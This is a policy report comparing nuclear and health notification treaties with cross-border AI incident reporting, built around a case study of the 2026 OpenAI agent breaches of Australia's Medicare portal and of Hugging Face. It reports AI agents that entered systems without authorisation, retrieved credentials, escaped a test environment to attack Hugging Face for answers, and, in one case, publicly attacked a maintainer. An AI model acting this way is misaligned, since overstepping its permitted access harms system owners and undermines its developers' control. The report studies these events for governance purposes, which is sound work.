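# Private AI developers as first holders of incident information in reporting between states

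## Background: AI incidents and how states notify one another

In September 2026 the Australian government learned from an email that an AI agent run by OpenAI, an American company, had broken into a web portal for data on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had sent the email to an inbox for public tip-offs, and nobody at the responsible agency noticed it for almost 36 hours, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails that a minister tabled in parliament.

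An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps with little human direction. When an agent does something dangerous, its developers are usually the first who can tell, and they may be in a different country from the people it harms. Governments have had rules for warning one another about nuclear accidents since 1986, and about disease outbreaks for longer. Those rules were designed for warnings that start with a government, but a warning about AI tends to start with a company. The information then has to go from the company to a government, and from there to the other governments that need it.

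### The terms

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or crosses a limit that people have set for it. A near miss is an event that caused no serious harm but easily could have. The two can overlap. For example, an agent that enters a server without permission but takes nothing sensitive has crossed a limit and could easily have caused serious harm.

Published definitions of an AI incident differ. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reserve "incident" for events that lead to actual harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights or other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm, including a near miss, is an "AI hazard". A serious incident involves,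 for example, a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a disaster is a serious incident that may exceed a society's capacity to cope. The paper leaves each jurisdiction to decide how severe the harm must be to count as serious.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents, alongside what they call harm events. They add that no definition had consensus as of July 2025. The definition matters because a law that makes companies report "incidents" would cover the agent on the server under Wei and Heim's definition, but might not under the OECD's unless somebody could point to a harm.

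The first holder is the person or body that first has enough information to recognise that an incident has happened. The home state is the country whose government has the most direct legal authority over the developer, usually where the developer is based. An affected state is any other country where the incident causes or threatens harm. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was the first holder, the United States was the home state and Australia was the affected state.

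An incident report is a formal notice of a particular event to a public authority. Onward sharing is when a government passes what a company has reported to it on to another government. If OpenAI had reported the breach to a US agency, and that agency had then told the Australian government, the agency's message would have been onward sharing. OpenAI instead emailed the affected state directly.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

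People who discuss AI incidents often treat several different activities as one. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, tries to distinguish these activities as follows.

| | Timing | Direction | Purpose |
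|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Ongoing | Many-way, among companies, researchers and governments | Collective learning and prevention |
| Incident reporting | After an incident, within a defined window | One-way, typically from industry to an authority | Awareness and oversight |
| Incident response | In real time, once someone has identified the incident | Depends on the context | Containment and repair |

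In practice, information sharing and incident reporting differ largely in what triggers them. Information sharing needs no trigger. A developer might brief a regulator on a worrying new capability because both sides find it useful, but it will stop if it expects doing so to lead to fines, lawsuits or an advantage for its rivals. An incident report follows a specific event that meets a defined threshold. The law usually requires the report, though a company can also report voluntarily. Response is the operational work of stopping the damage and recovering from it. The developer's own technical, legal and security staff lead it, and government agencies join in serious cases. The Forum warns against assuming that an authority that receives reports can act on them.

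This scheme leaves near misses to voluntary reporting. The Forum argues that many of them will not meet the threshold for a formal report and that voluntary channels generally suit them better. It also argues that overly broad mandatory triggers would bring authorities more reports than they could handle and make companies more reluctant to share early warnings. The Forum's members are the firms that would have to report, so one would expect them to prefer narrow duties. But the concern has some independent support from Wei and Heim, who reviewed reporting systems in nine American safety-critical industries. They observe that few systems manage to serve both learning and accountability, because the prospect of a penalty deters the candid reports that learning depends on.

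For foreign governments, though, the arrangement leaves gaps. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a sharing agreement in March 2025, but it has so far operated as a pilot among those companies, and the Forum still describes sharing with governments as something to explore. At a workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that May, the Forum also stated that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. A near miss that threatened another country could therefore stay below the reporting threshold and circulate only among developers. Even a full incident report goes only from industry to an authority. The three-way scheme does not address what that authority owes to other states, which is the question the older treaties were written to settle.

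### The nuclear convention of 1986

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) dates from 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl. It came into force within about a month because it needed only three states to consent, and Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway did so on the first day. The Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) listed 133 parties, four of them international organisations.

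Under Article 1, the Convention applies to accidents involving listed facilities or activities, such as reactors, fuel plants and shipments of nuclear waste. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape, and the release must have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that could matter for safety in another state. The article covers a state's own facilities and those of "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control". The Convention therefore covers a private power company's accident, but the government with jurisdiction over the company has the duty to notify.

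Article 2 divides that duty into a quick notice and a fuller account. The state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and every state that the accident physically affects or may affect, and tell them what happened, when, and exactly where. It can contact the other states directly or go through the IAEA. It must then promptly supply whatever information would help those states limit the radiological consequences. Article 5 lists what belongs in this fuller account:

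- the facility and the assumed or established cause
- the quantity, composition and probable form of the release
- weather conditions and the results of environmental monitoring
- protective measures outside the site, and how the release will probably behave over time

The government must provide these data only "as then available" to it, and must add to them as the emergency develops. Recipients may use them freely unless the notifying state gave them in confidence.

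Under Article 4, the IAEA relays a notification at once to its members, the Convention's parties, other states that may be affected and relevant international organisations. It gives the fuller information to members and parties that ask for it. Under Article 7, every party names a contact point reachable at any hour. Notification is optional for accidents outside the scope of Article 1.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident sets no deadline in hours for notification. It also does not require a plant's operator to tell its own government anything, which leaves that step to national law. The IAEA starts relaying information to other states when it receives a notification, and the convention gives it no procedure to follow if a government stays silent. If talks fail to settle a dispute within a year, an aggrieved state can take it to arbitration or the International Court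 of Justice, unless either state opted out of that clause when it joined.

### The Health Regulations of 2005

The rules on disease go further on this point. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, the member states of the World Health Organization rewrote an older, narrower set of rules as the *International Health Regulations (2005)*. The regulations bind every member state that does not formally object, even if it has not ratified them.

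Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), each country designates a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at all times. Amendments agreed in 2024 added a national authority to coordinate the work within each country. For countries not bound by an earlier round of amendments, these were due to take effect on 19 September 2026, according to the timetable WHO (2024) sent to governments.

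Under Article 6, a government assesses health events on its territory with a standard decision instrument. If an event may amount to a public health emergency of international concern, the focal point must notify WHO within 24 hours. Such an emergency is, roughly, an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may call for a coordinated response. The 24 hours start at the assessment, not when the first case occurs or a hospital laboratory notices something odd, so a country that is slow to assess an event can notify WHO late without breaking the rule. National procedures also have to fit within the 24 hours. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, officials draft the notification with disease experts and need the health ministry's sign-off before sending it to WHO.

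Article 9 has no counterpart in the nuclear convention. WHO may take into account reports from sources other than the official ones. The article does not list these sources, and its wording is wide enough for a newspaper, a doctor or a company. The procedure runs in steps:

1. WHO assesses the report by established epidemiological principles.
2. Before acting on it, WHO puts it to the government of the country where the event is allegedly happening and asks for verification.
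3. Under Article 10 that government has 24 hours to give a first reply or acknowledgement, and the same 24 hours to supply the public health information it has.
4. WHO offers to help assess the danger. If the government declines, and the risk is large enough to justify it, WHO "should" share what it knows with other countries.

WHO also learns of health risks from other governments. A country that finds evidence of a health risk outside its own territory, such as an infected traveller or contaminated goods, must, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours.

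The confidentiality rules give governments a modest reason to notify WHO themselves. Under Article 11, WHO generally may not share a state's own notification with all other countries until certain conditions are met, such as WHO declaring an emergency or confirming international spread. This restriction does not cover reports from unofficial sources. In principle, a government that notifies WHO therefore keeps more control over who hears of the event than one that waits for WHO to ask.

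Under the Health Regulations, WHO may consider reports from unofficial sources such as a doctor or a company, but the duty to notify, verify and keep supplying information lies with the state, as it does in the nuclear convention. Both instruments are based on the assumption that a government knows what is happening on its territory or can find out quickly. The Health Regulations depend on that assumption slightly less because they let outsiders start the process.

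### What exists for AI

There seems to be no binding equivalent for AI. Wei and Heim found in July 2025 that international institutions had called for AI incident reporting but had not yet enacted or implemented it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, described governments and standards bodies as still exploring the idea. These surveys are more than a year old, and a treaty could have followed, but none played a visible part in September 2026, when the warning to Australia arrived in a public inbox. The European Union and California do require companies to report certain events, but to their own authorities.

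The OECD has produced a common form for reporting AI incidents and hazards. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out 29 items of information that a report might contain. They started with 88 candidates from four existing schemes, including a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls. They kept the ten items that appeared in at least three of the schemes and added nineteen to fill gaps. Anyone may submit a report, including regulators, users, victims and the developer's employees. The severity scale includes hazards, so reports can also cover near misses. The common form is meant to let countries compare reports and learn from one another's cases.

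The OECD's register of AI policies lists the *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* as non-binding, so countries are free to ignore it. Perset and colleagues present it as a complement to national schemes. The framework defines the data in a report but leaves open who must file one, by when, and which governments should receive it. Any exchange between countries would still be subject to their laws on privacy, intellectual property and security.

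The mandatory fields fall far short of what an early-warning system would need. Seven of the 29 fields are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, details of the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date, the country of the incident and the developer's name are all optional. That is reasonable for a statistical record, since a partial report is better than none. The nuclear convention, by contrast, calls for the time and place of the accident in the first message.

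The OECD also runs an AI Incidents Monitor and plans to use the form there to accept submissions from the public. When Perset and colleagues wrote, the monitor gathered its cases from news reports, so a government that relied on it would have learned of an incident only after journalists had reported it.

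## What changes when a company knows before any government

Under the nuclear convention and the Health Regulations, only governments have a duty to notify. The case for thinking that this would fail for AI runs as follows:

1. The decisive evidence of an AI incident is inside the company that built the system. It consists of logs, records of training and test runs, and the behaviour of models that the company has not released.
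2. The home state cannot notify other states of something it does not know.
3. The company's interests differ from the home state's, so the company will not always tell the home state what it knows.
4. Therefore a duty that binds only states will miss incidents.

### Where the evidence is

The Medicare breach fits the first premise well. In its public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI says its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. The agent was not on sale, so no customer could have noticed it misbehaving. OpenAI found the breach by searching its own records. Information Age dates the breach to 19 June and reports that OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI therefore held the evidence for up to eight weeks before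 recognising it.

Much other safety information originates with developers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) listed what developers could usefully tell governments, including the design of current and planned training runs, the results of safety tests, near misses, and evidence that a model can deceive people or help build weapons. It described an "information deficit" between industry and government. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had requested, found "systemic opacity" in the industry, including over safety practices and testing before release. It recommended a system for reporting harmful events, mainly to track the effects of AI after release, but a system limited to that purpose would have missed the Medicare breach.

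Some incidents first come to light outside the companies involved. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested on ten incidents whether a set of criteria would flag the ones that need an international response. In one, Anthropic detected and disrupted a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that was using its coding tool, which fits the premise that developers know first. But in another, outside security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered a set of influence campaigns in which Russian military intelligence used AI to mass-produce fake news. Gomez and colleagues conclude that even perfect visibility across all developers would not have revealed that pattern.

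Sometimes the victim and the developer each know only part of what happened. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked them because somebody had used them in an attack, which was how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did, but apparently not who was behind it.

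A developer may also never find every incident. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found signs of attacks by OpenAI's agents that the company had not disclosed. Either OpenAI had kept quiet about them or it did not know. The premise that the company knows first is therefore slightly too strong. When an agent acts on its own, the developer usually has the evidence that ties the event to a particular AI system, but it may not have looked at that evidence, and outsiders may notice the damage first.

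### What the home state can find out

The second premise is nearly self-evident, since no government can pass on news it has not heard. It matters more whether the home state could find out about an incident without waiting for the company to volunteer the information.

Regulators currently have difficulty getting information from companies, especially about systems that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem. A regulator cannot demand information about a system until it establishes that the law covers that system, but to establish this it needs facts that the company holds, such as how much computing power went into training, what the system can do and how the company uses it. If the system is internal, the regulator may not even know which company to ask.

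A government that must report only what it knows also has little reason to look for incidents, much as the Health Regulations give it little reason to finish an assessment quickly.

A defender of the older model can reply that governments can fix this themselves. A state that owes other states a warning has a motive to make its companies report, and the nuclear convention leaves that step to national law. A duty on states therefore seems useful, but insufficient without a domestic duty on companies. It is less clear whether governments would add the domestic duty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI in eight of its twenty jurisdictions: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Canada and the Emirates already have institutions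 that could support such a duty. Because the survey covers middle powers, it leaves out the United States, where OpenAI is based, so it bears more on how readily governments legislate than on the Medicare case.

### Whose interests differ

A company that reports an incident takes on legal and commercial risks, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Gomez and colleagues call the resulting pattern "detection asymmetry": for most types of AI incident, developers can see the hazard first but have the least institutional incentive to report it. The company's home state has wider concerns, such as protecting its residents and staying on good terms with other governments.

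The interests are only partly opposed, though. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, about four weeks after documenting the breach. The argument holds even if companies only sometimes stay silent or report too late for the warning to be of much use.

The premise also leaves out a second conflict, between the home state and the affected state. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, observes that in environmental treaties a government wants to protect its citizens from foreign pollution but also to spare its own industry expensive controls. A government with a valuable AI industry could be similarly torn over a report that embarrasses one of its companies. Governments also neglect reporting for more ordinary reasons. Dai cites a US audit of seven environmental treaties, which found that only 13 of 57 parties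 had filed any report in 1990. Getting companies to inform their home government therefore solves only part of the problem.

### Nuclear operators and hospitals also knew first

A reactor's control room staff know about an accident before any minister does, and a doctor sees the first patient before the health ministry hears of an outbreak. States still chose to bind only themselves to report such events. One could therefore object that governments not knowing first is nothing new, and that rules binding only states should be enough for AI incidents too.

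Part of the answer is that other countries can detect radiation and disease for themselves. Dai asks whether the victims of a treaty violation can notice its effect and whether they can tell who caused it. If they can do both, they can easily monitor compliance. An exporter that runs into an illegal import restriction notices it at once and knows which government imposed it. By contrast, nobody feels damage to the ozone layer, and a fishing fleet with shrinking catches may not know who has been overfishing. Dai was writing about broken treaties, but the same two tests are also useful for accidents.

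Other countries can detect radioactive fallout. In April 1986, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected contamination from Chernobyl before the Soviet government had announced the accident. An infected traveller can also fall ill abroad, where a laboratory can identify the disease, although tracing its origin may take longer. A government that conceals either kind of event runs a real risk of being exposed by its neighbours, which gives it a reason to learn of such events early and report them.

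Those affected by an AI incident often do not know that it happened, or do not know its source. Services Australia did not know about the June breach until its staff read OpenAI's email in September. Hugging Face could see the effect of an attack but apparently not its source. In another case that Gomez and colleagues examined, an AI coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The maintainer almost certainly noticed, but the agent's operator and the model behind it remained unidentified.

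The contrast has exceptions. Dai notes that South Africa kept its nuclear activities out of public view for about twenty years. Transluce connected some attacks to OpenAI's agents from outside the company. Still, a neighbour's instruments seem much less likely to reveal an AI incident that a government has not disclosed.

Licensing and inspection are another difference. A nuclear operator needs a licence before it can start a reactor, so the government knows where the reactors are and can send inspectors. Most countries require doctors to report certain diseases, and many governments run hospitals themselves. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states even let an international body, the IAEA, into nuclear facilities. According to Dai, it routinely inspects safeguarded facilities every six months and checks operators' records against the nuclear material on site. These inspections are meant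 to detect material diverted to weapons, not safety faults, but they show how much access states will grant when they care enough. Kolt and colleagues compare AI with aviation, where regulators can carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology, and with finance, where regulators get privileged access to new products. They saw nothing comparable for frontier AI in 2024. Unlike the lack of a physical trace, this is a gap governments could close by passing laws.

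A reactor or a hospital is in one place, under one government, and the danger spreads outwards from there. An AI developer can train a model in one country and have users in most of the others, and its agents can reach any server on the internet. Transluce linked attacks on an Australian health agency and on Data USA, a platform for American government data, to the same group of OpenAI agents. In a case like this, the developer's home state is no closer to the damage than the affected states are, and it may have no sensors, patients or inspectors through which it would learn of the incident sooner.

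A company's global business weakens its home state's position, but it also gives affected states some leverage. OpenAI wants to operate in Australia, and in its apology it promised to work with the country on how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. Sweden had no comparable leverage over the operators of Chernobyl. Direct notice from the company to the affected state is therefore more realistic than it was in 1986.

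Private companies in other fields have also known about incidents before any government did. But when a company kept quiet, the older reporting arrangements could rely on outside detection and on domestic licences and inspections. For AI, these checks are weak or missing.

Dai's theory also suggests that states would pay for a central monitoring body, as they did with the IAEA's inspections, if governments want to protect the victims and the victims cannot easily detect violations. The Medicare breach appears to fit these conditions, since the victim was itself a government agency. Dai adds that such a body is easier to set up when a few states want it enough to bear the whole cost. For AI, the states with the most money and expertise may also be the ones whose companies the body would inspect, which could help explain why governments have not created one.

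### The route as a chain

Suppose that an incident has happened and that the affected state can hear of it only through the home state. The company has to detect the incident, report it to the home state, and then rely on the home state to pass the report on. Let

- *d* be the chance that the company detects the incident
- *r* be the chance that it reports an incident it has detected
- *s* be the chance that the home state passes on a report it has received.

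The chance that the affected state learns of the incident is then *d* × *r* × *s*. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, but if, for illustration, *d* = 0.6, *r* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.4, the affected state learns of about one incident in eight, even though each step alone looks only moderately unreliable.

| Case | Calculation | Chance that the affected state learns |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.12 |
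| The company detects more (*d* = 0.9) | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.18 |
| The company reports more (*r* = 0.9) | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4 | 0.216 |
| The home state passes on more (*s* = 0.9) | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.27 |
| The company may also notify the affected state directly (chance 0.5) | 0.6 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) | 0.36 |

On these numbers, even if a law raised reporting from 50% to 90%, the affected state would still be unaware of almost four in five incidents, because the home state passes on so few of the reports it gets.

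Adding a direct notice works better, even with *r* still at 0.5. Once the company has detected an incident, the route through the home state has a 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 chance of working, and the direct notice has a 0.5 chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6. Multiplying this by the 0.6 chance of detection gives 0.36, three times the starting value.

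The company's ability to detect incidents limits all of these routes. Even if the company reported everything it found to both its own government and the affected state, the affected state would learn of only 60% of incidents, because the company would not know about the rest. Only better detection, or an outsider who notices incidents independently, could raise that share.

Assuming independence is generous, since the same company decides whether to send each message. If it tells either both governments or neither, the home state adds nothing, and the chance falls from 0.36 to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If it always tells exactly one, the messages cover different incidents, and the chance rises to 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.42. Direct notice helps in all three cases, though by different amounts.

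The links in the main chain may also depend on one another. A company might readily report minor incidents but hesitate over serious ones. Its average reporting rate would then overstate the chance that it reports a serious one. The product is correct only if *r* and *s* refer to the same kind of incident as *d*.

The model also does not account for delay. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia almost twelve weeks after the breach, and the agency's staff took another five days, until 15 September, to confirm that the vulnerability existed. A direct notice helps only if somebody reads it, believes it and can still act on it, so a realistic figure for that link would have to reflect all three conditions.

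### Data, definitions and triggers

So far *d* and *r* have been single numbers. Gomez and colleagues explain in more detail why they might be low. In their analysis, any rule for escalating AI incidents rests on three layers. The bottom layer is data, meaning who can detect what. The middle layer is definitions, which determine what counts as an incident, how to grade the harm, and whether to assess events singly or together. The top layer is triggers, the thresholds and logic that determine when somebody must act. A gap in one layer affects the layers above it, so a well-written trigger can fail because nobody has the data to apply it.

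A developer may notice the theft of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that somebody else could use to run the model, but it cannot see what the thieves do afterwards. A hospital or a police force may later see the harm but, not knowing about the theft, cannot connect the two. If the law requires a report only after confirmed harm, the developer cannot tell whether the threshold has been met. In the terms of the chain, *d* is high and *r* is close to zero, although nobody has decided to conceal anything. Gomez and colleagues would have some events trigger a report whether or not harm has followed, much as the Health Regulations require countries to notify any case of smallpox.

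Gaps in definitions are harder to see. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude and found a potential for severe "disempowerment" in fewer than one in a thousand. Gomez and colleagues point out that these categories overlap but are not the same, so a regulator could neither compare the two figures nor add them up. Neither case has a single event that would trigger a reporting deadline, either. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal rise in the rate of harm instead, but that requires agreed categories and continuous data, and the developers have published only occasional snapshots.

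Some triggers need data from several companies. If agents from two developers exploited the same weakness, each company might see one minor event, and only somebody with both reports would see the pattern. None of the reporting duties in the survey of twenty jurisdictions requires combining reports across providers. Even the European Union, which comes closest to a complete chain, receives each provider's reports separately.

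Gomez and colleagues chose their ten incidents to cover different kinds of risk and acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some of the incidents differently. Their study can therefore show how a reporting rule fails, but not how often. In the Medicare breach, the trouble began in the bottom layer, because OpenAI had nothing to report until it searched its logs. A stricter definition or a shorter deadline would not have changed that.

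## Who knew first in the incidents of 2026

Up to four dates matter in each of the year's known incidents: when the event happened, when somebody recognised it, when those affected heard of it, and when the public did. A long delay in recognising an event is a detection problem and needs a different remedy from a long delay in warning those affected once it has been recognised, which is a reporting problem.

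The Medicare breach is the best documented of these incidents. On 23 November 2026 Katy Gallagher, Australia's minister for government services, tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it, which Senator Fatima Payman had requested. Together with the statements by OpenAI and the prime minister, these messages let readers follow the warning almost day by day.

### From the breach to the announcement

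The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's account of the agent's task, which was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the agent had trouble finding the answer, it got into non-public parts of the Medicare statistics portal, where it read internal files and wrote some of its own.

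Information Age dates the breach to between 4 and 5 a.m. on Friday 19 June, eastern Australian time. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the transcript of the public announcement, gives an earlier date, probably because it was still 18 June in the United States.

The portal holds aggregate figures, such as Medicare spending. Neither OpenAI nor the government has reported evidence that the agent reached an individual's medical records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

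OpenAI noticed nothing until its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July prompted it to review earlier runs. Its internal record of the Medicare breach dates from 12 August at the latest, so it may have known of the breach slightly earlier.

OpenAI's email to Services Australia arrived at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September. The company reported a "security vulnerability", outlined what its model had done, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Staff were supposed to check the public inbox daily, but they didn't find the email until 2.12 pm on Friday.

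On Monday the agency's cybersecurity staff began checking whether the weakness was real, and their chief gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up". Analysts kept working on it overnight. On Tuesday 15 September the team confirmed the vulnerability, and Services Australia reported OpenAI's email to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the country's signals intelligence agency.

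Gallagher then learned of the breach at the end of that week, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and his office learned of it over the weekend. According to Information Age, it took nine days from OpenAI's email for the news to reach the prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute. Albanese announced the breach in New York on 24 September, Australian time.

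| Date in Australia | Step | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI documents the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability and tell the Cyber Security Centre | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the cyber coordinators know | 92 |
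| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |
| 23 November | Gallagher tables the documents | 157 |

### The company's delay and the government's

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 97 days before the announcement, and the Australian government for the other 14. OpenAI did not recognise the breach for about 54 days, then knew about it for at least 29 days without telling anyone at Services Australia.

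If a law had required OpenAI to notify the agency within 24 hours of documenting the breach, the email would have arrived on about day 55 instead of day 83. If OpenAI had instead spotted the breach within a day and then waited the same 29 days, the email would have arrived on about day 30. In this case, faster detection would have saved nearly twice as much time as a strict deadline.

The 29 days are harder to excuse, though, because OpenAI knew the whole time of a working way into a foreign government's server. Services Australia did not know, so it could not fix the weakness, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

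Nobody in the government read the email for about a day and a half. Confirming the weakness took another four days, including a weekend. Staff were already strengthening the portal's defences on Monday, before they had confirmed the problem, so the government's delay probably did less harm than one might expect from the nine days, at least to the portal itself.

The slow start mattered more for the rest of the government, because OpenAI's agents had also been active on the websites of other Australian public bodies. The officials who coordinate cyber security across government could not ask about those until they had heard of the first case. The Cyber Security Centre learned of that case about four days before they did. Albanese said the details were not clear at that stage.

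The last five days of delay were at least partly the government's choice. Albanese told reporters that the government had needed to ascertain the facts. The tabled messages show that staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. A government that learns of an incident from a company does not control when the public hears about it, because the company can publish at any time.

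The government was also slow to describe its own part. When a journalist at the press conference asked how long the email had sat in the public mailbox, Prime Minister Albanese did not say and moved on to the report to the Cyber Security Centre on 15 September. The documents released two months later showed that it had sat there for almost 36 hours. Albanese had fairly criticised OpenAI for the delay and for using a public mailbox, but an agency that publishes an address for security warnings also has to read what arrives there.

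### OpenAI's explanation and apology

In OpenAI's first public response, a spokesperson said the company had notified the organisations and was giving them technical information (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). The spokesperson did not concede in that statement that the notice had come late.

OpenAI apologized in writing on 29 September. It said it was "working to do better in the future" and called the breach a new kind of cyber incident. Albanese replied that the company had been constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

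A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026).

Kwon explained the delay separately from the choice of inbox. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) quotes Kwon as saying that OpenAI "wanted to understand more of the facts" before contacting those affected. Kwon added that OpenAI had since learned it was better to inform people even with partial information.

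The extra month did not produce an accurate notice, though the wish to get the facts straight is understandable. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. In its apology 19 days later, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved from Services Australia. OpenAI may have discovered this only after sending the email, but the recipients still had to revise what they knew, as they would have after an earlier, rougher warning. The nuclear convention allows for this with a quick first notice and a fuller account later.

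As for the inbox, Kwon said OpenAI's staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Kwon accepted in retrospect that going directly to government officials would have been more appropriate. Kwon also said communication inside OpenAI about the breach could have been much better.

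This explanation is plausible. A researcher who finds a weakness in a government website would normally write to such an address. But OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had already been inside the system, which concerns ministers as well as technicians. The heading "security vulnerability" may have made that easier to miss. The agency's staff spent their first days checking whether the vulnerability existed, and on Monday their chief still described it to colleagues as a potential one.

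OpenAI promised the inquiry that in future it would notify affected parties immediately, update them regularly, and do more monitoring while it trains new models. If OpenAI keeps its promise to notify immediately, the 29 days should shrink to very few, but only the added monitoring would shorten the other 54 days.

At the hearing, Kwon agreed with a suggestion that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. OpenAI has an interest in that answer because it makes the company's disclosure look more valuable, but nothing in the timeline contradicts it. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes a security researcher, Ax Sharma, who thought the main lesson was how long both OpenAI and the Australian government took to detect the incident.

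### What the company's logs could not settle

The Medicare portal was one of several Australian targets. In its apology, OpenAI named three other public bodies whose websites its agents had used and explained what it thought had happened at each.

The agents tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The material they did download appears to have been public already. Information Age's timeline places a failed attempt at the institute just before the agent turned to Services Australia. This was arguably a near miss for the institute, and there is no sign that it put anyone on alert.

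At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, an agent used a public mapping tool and received configuration data and logs, but no individual crime records.

In Victoria, OpenAI could not tell whether an incident had taken place. Its agents had retrieved survey statistics and settings from a health reporting system, but whether outsiders were allowed to have these depended on the access policies of the agency that ran it. Neither OpenAI nor the agency could be the first holder in the full sense until they shared what OpenAI knew about its agents' actions and what the agency knew about its own policies.

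This weakens the case for waiting until an internal investigation is complete, because some of the facts a developer needs are known to people it has not yet contacted.

Searching the logs is also expensive. OpenAI began reviewing its logs, which went back to November 2025, only after an outsider had caught its agents. By early October it was spending more than US$500,000 a day, using its models to search about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data on some 7,000 specialised processors. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations around the world. A smaller developer could hardly afford a search on this scale.

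### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

Hugging Face, the outsider, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). During an internal test of their hacking abilities, agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers.

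Hugging Face was the first holder of information about this incident. It knew that an AI agent had attacked it, though apparently not whose agent it was. The public did not learn whose it was for five days. Hugging Face, the victim, published before the developer had identified itself, which is the reverse of the usual order.

Arnold and Llerena wrote while much was still unknown, and their open questions included how OpenAI had detected the breach, how long that had taken and how quickly the company had alerted those affected. Willison's account of the revoked credentials explains how OpenAI found out. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), OpenAI later published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation. Whether any law required OpenAI to report the attack is disputed.

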